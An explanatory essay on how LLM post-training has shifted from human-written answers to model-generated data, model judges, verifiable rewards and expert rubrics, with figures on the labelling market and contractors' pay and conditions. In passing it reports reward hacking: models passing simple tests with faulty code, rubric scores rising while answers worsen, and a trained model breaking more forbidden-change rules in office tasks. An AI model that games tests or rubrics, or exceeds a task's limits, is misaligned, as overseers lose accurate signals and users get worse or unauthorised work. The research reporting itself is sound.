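*Self-Instruct* (2022) said that people find instruction data hard to write because inventing new tasks takes creativity and answering them takes expertise. In its method, a base model sees some existing tasks and writes new ones with answers, a program filters the results, and the developer fine-tunes the model on what is left. The process starts from only 175 human-written instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The Alpaca dataset used the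 same method to produce questions but took its answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so it benefited from the human labels used to train that model.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, shows how far this has gone. These are some of the demonstrations in its SFT data:

| Subject | Demonstrations | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, excluding proofs | 3.7 million | Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
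| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Research with a web browser | 21,700 | GPT-OSS-120B |

InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. The 7.2 million answers in mathematics and programming would have cost $54 million at the $7.50 per answer assumed earlier for general requests, or $1.5 billion at the expert rate of $210.

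Much of the remaining work is filtering. For software repairs, a program discards attempts in which the model edits code without running any tests, or alternates between editing and testing without making progress. For conversations, one model writes several replies and another picks the best. A model also plays the user, following strategies that people wrote, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. Some of the earlier replies in these conversations are deliberately second-rate, and the model being trained learns only from the last reply. This gives it practice in responding well after a poor reply, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide.

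People also wrote the programming problems, mostly for contest websites, and NVIDIA worked with data vendors on research questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer.

A model that learns from another model's answers can copy its mistakes. Filtering catches some of them, but it works better for code, which a program can run, than for an essay. The knowledge mismatch also remains if the model that writes the answers knows more than the one that learns from them.

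Newer methods have the model in training write the answer and a stronger or more specialised "teacher" model mark every token. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the signal for each token is:

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gave it 10%, the signal is +1.4, and training makes that token more probable. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student gave it 20%, the signal is −3.0. The student learns from its own drafts, as with comparisons, and gets information about every token, as with demonstrations. NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers for this method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes using the same general method in place of the last stage of reinforcement learning. Both developers trained their teachers mainly with the substitutes described below.

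### Comparisons judged by a model

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chose between two answers using a written principle, such as that the less harmful answer is better. These choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. Anthropic used the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) for training on the model's choices. Lee and colleagues at Google later found that people liked summaries from a model trained with RLAIF about as much as those from a model trained on human comparisons.

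Developers now routinely use model judges, but some still use human preferences. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a judge compares each answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B and scores it on several criteria, and the scores are averaged. NVIDIA also collected new preference data for this stage.

DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-V4 and stopped using reward models that give a single number, because they need extensive human annotation. On tasks that a program can't check, the language model judges its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. DeepSeek reports that this worked well with only a "minimal set" of human annotations, but doesn't say how many.

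The writer and the judge may make the same mistakes. A model that has learned a false claim may write it and then approve it. Collecting more judgements would not correct this, as with Ye and colleagues' unreliable judges. Even a small set of human labels may be important, because it can reveal errors that the model's own judgements miss.

### Automatic checks for mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, a known answer or a unit test can replace the judge as the source of reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) credits DeepSeek-R1 with using such rewards for reasoning on a large scale, and Tülu 3 with making them a stage of an open training recipe.

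The model usually makes several attempts at each problem. In Mehta and Chen's version, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes right attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable, without anyone having to write a solution.

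Training with verifiable rewards can be a very effective replacement for demonstrations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compared a model trained this way with one heavily fine-tuned on demonstrations. Even after fairly short training, the model trained with verifiable rewards was at least as accurate in every area tested. But it had started from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that a developer could leave demonstrations out.

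A problem is useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't. When all the attempts get the same reward, subtracting the average leaves zero, and there is nothing to learn. With 16 attempts per problem, the number used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is:

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

Here p is the model's chance of solving the problem on one attempt. The result is almost 100% when p is 50%, 15% when p is 1% or 99%, and 1.6% when p is 99.9%. Problems therefore become less useful once the model almost always solves them, and somebody has to supply harder ones.

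Right-or-wrong rewards also have gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that a mathematics answer reached by faulty reasoning gets full marks if the final number is right. Tests of a program can be incomplete, and Wen and colleagues found that models learned to pass simple tests with faulty code. Most requests also have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method needs a correct answer to check against, which a financial analysis or advertising copy doesn't have.

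### Criteria written by experts

A rubric extends automatic marking to such tasks. An expert writes a list of things that a good answer should do, and a language model decides whether each answer does them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as the simplest case, a rubric with one criterion. With more than one, the score is often a weighted average, as in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026):

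score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ reflects how important a criterion is, and sᵢ is between 0 and 1 depending on how well the answer meets it. Here is an invented rubric for the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old:

| Criterion | Weight | A clear explanation | "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that people travelled to the Moon | 3 | 1 | 0 |
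| Contains nothing false | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains nothing frightening | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Has no more than five sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.67** |

The stray request is useless, but it gets two thirds of the marks because it does nothing wrong. Rubrics need careful design for this reason. Mehta and Chen used a formula for two of their datasets that gives a bonus for meeting every criterion:

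reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of criteria met, and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Meeting nine of ten criteria gives a reward of 0.6, and meeting all ten gives 1. Under this formula, the stray request would get 0.5.

Mehta and Chen trained five copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super, an already post-trained model, each on a different set of expert-written tasks without demonstrations. The table shows one benchmark for each copy.

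| What experts wrote | How an attempt was graded | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to change real software | Hidden tests, all of which must pass | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Requests with many constraints, and rubrics | Model judge | MultiChallenge | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Office tasks in a simulated company, with lists of what must and must not change | Model judge | AutomationBench | 14.8% | 27.5% |
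| Questions about professional charts, and answers | Model judge | ChartMuseum | 79.4% | 85.8% |
| Questions about PDF documents, and rubrics | Model judge | GDP.pdf | 10.4% | 24.2% |

This is good evidence that rubrics and tests can improve a strong model without written answers. But the study doesn't show that experts have to write the rubrics and tests, because it didn't compare them with cheaper tasks written by a model. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the five datasets and sells such data. Some of the gains were narrow. The copy trained on software tasks did no better than before on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark.

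The results also suggest that experts have to write a limit into the training criteria if they want a model to respect it. On AutomationBench, the copy trained on office tasks broke fewer of the tasks' rules than the original model, and its training rubrics had penalised forbidden changes. The copy trained on documents had no such rubrics. It completed more of the same office tasks than the original model, but the share in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%.

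Experts make mistakes too. An audit of GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks, judged 49 criteria to be broken. The trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0% after these were removed and another 27 were regraded under clearer instructions. AI models carried out the audit, so checking rubrics no longer requires a person at every step.

A model can exploit a rubric much as it can exploit a reward model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models whose rubric scores rise while their answers get worse. One of its precautions is to subtract up to half a point from the reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training can tolerate some wrong rewards, but notes that rubric training depends strongly on the judge's quality.

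Models have started to write the rubrics as well. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 medical prompts, using rubrics that another model had written. It then tested the trained model on 500 new prompts with rubrics written by experts, and concluded that the generated rubrics gave a useful training signal. If this holds more widely, experts could write far fewer rubrics for training and concentrate on rubrics for testing.

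### Labelling compared with computing

Zhu and Kang estimated how much developers spend on human data compared with computing. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenues of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox with the total reported computing costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing costs.

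The two totals cover different things. A labelling company's revenue includes everything it sold that year, whether the data went into a released model, a failed experiment or a test. The computing total includes only each model's final training run, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. The estimate suggests that human data is a major expense, but it can't show that developers spend three times as much on people as on computing.

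Their growth figure is less convincing and probably doesn't describe the market as a whole. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, and attribute much of the increase to Mercor. But Weinberg, in *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*, reported half-year sales of almost $400 million, which implies about $100 million in the same half of the previous year. If those halves were in 2023 and 2024, an 88-fold rise would put the whole market above $8.8 billion in 2024, about ten times Scale AI's revenue that year.

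Zhu and Kang also looked at individual models, including MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per example, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. This result depends largely on the assumed price, since at $7.50 per example the labels would have cost about $1 million, or twice as much as the computing. The calculation also assumes that people labelled every example, but a model could have produced some of them.

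### The market in 2026

More recent figures cover labelling companies' revenue, but not how much of their data goes into any one model. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two years earlier, its gross revenue was $10 million, according to Hornstein's *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*.

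Growth seems to have continued since then. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Mercor's competitor Handshake was earning at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year from AI training. These rates extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company has actually earned.

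Mercor's gross revenue includes what it pays its workers. Their share is about two thirds, according to Qiezi (2026), *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. At that share, Mercor paid contractors roughly $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. In November 2025, Bloomberg put the figure at more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

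### Advertised and received pay

Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists who study condensed matter and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are the high end of a very wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from the job boards of many platforms. In early December 2026, it showed these median advertised rates:

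| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

The rates differ partly because the platforms hire in different countries. They also don't reflect how many hours a worker gets. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last for weeks or months.

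By a rough calculation, the average worker seems to receive much less than the advertised rates might imply. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that was the average for the first half of 2026, $410 million comes to about $525 per person per week. That is the pay for a little over ten hours at $50 an hour, or less than an hour and a half at $400. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, so only a small fraction can be working at any one time.

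Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers from across the industry for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, Katya, a former journalist and marketing writer, joined a Mercor project to write questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took several hours and paid well. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later, according to ifeng's *Their new job is teaching AI to replace them* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's report. On a later project, she had to do much the same work and also find questions that the model would get wrong, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

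Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described this pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. A retail expert's limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5, and then to 3.5. At $50 an hour, someone who still needed 8 hours but was paid for 3.5 would earn about $22 for each hour worked. Some workers put in unpaid time. A television writer called Chris switched off the monitoring software while reading instructions or after running over the limit, for fear of losing the work.

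New tasks could also arrive at any time. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* quotes a passage from the English version in which one worker asked how long the evening's tasks would last and another replied, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not".

The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Dzieza's interviews can't show how common these experiences are, since people with grievances may be more willing to talk. But Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) similarly describes the work as precarious, even for highly qualified people who earn $150 an hour or more.

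These conditions can also affect the data. After the time limits got shorter, the retail expert asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write questions they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human. So a developer who pays for human expertise may sometimes get a model's work instead.

### Fewer labels at a higher price

Each training example now needs far less human work. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour takes five hours to write a task and its rubric. If the model attempts the task 16 times on each of eight passes through the data, this $500 of work provides scores for 128 answers, at about $3.90 each plus computing. Paying the same expert to grade those answers by hand, at half an hour each, would cost $6,400.

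But total spending on people has risen, because developers now want models to do professional work, where each task costs more to write. Dzieza found experts still writing ideal answers to go with rubrics, and others explaining their reasoning step by step for a model to learn from. In some projects, teams of lawyers or consultants act out the work of an imaginary company for days and produce a hundred or more documents. Another team then uses them to write tasks that the model can't yet do.

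People now need to write fewer of the ordinary answers that InstructGPT's labellers wrote, because existing models can supply most of them. For specialist work, people have mostly moved from writing and comparing answers to writing tasks, tests and criteria. Models may take over some of this work too if they become good enough at writing rubrics. Mercor is investing in practice environments for AI agents and bought Deeptune, a company that recreates business software for this purpose. These environments let a model make many more attempts without a person watching, but somebody still has to decide what counts as doing the job well.
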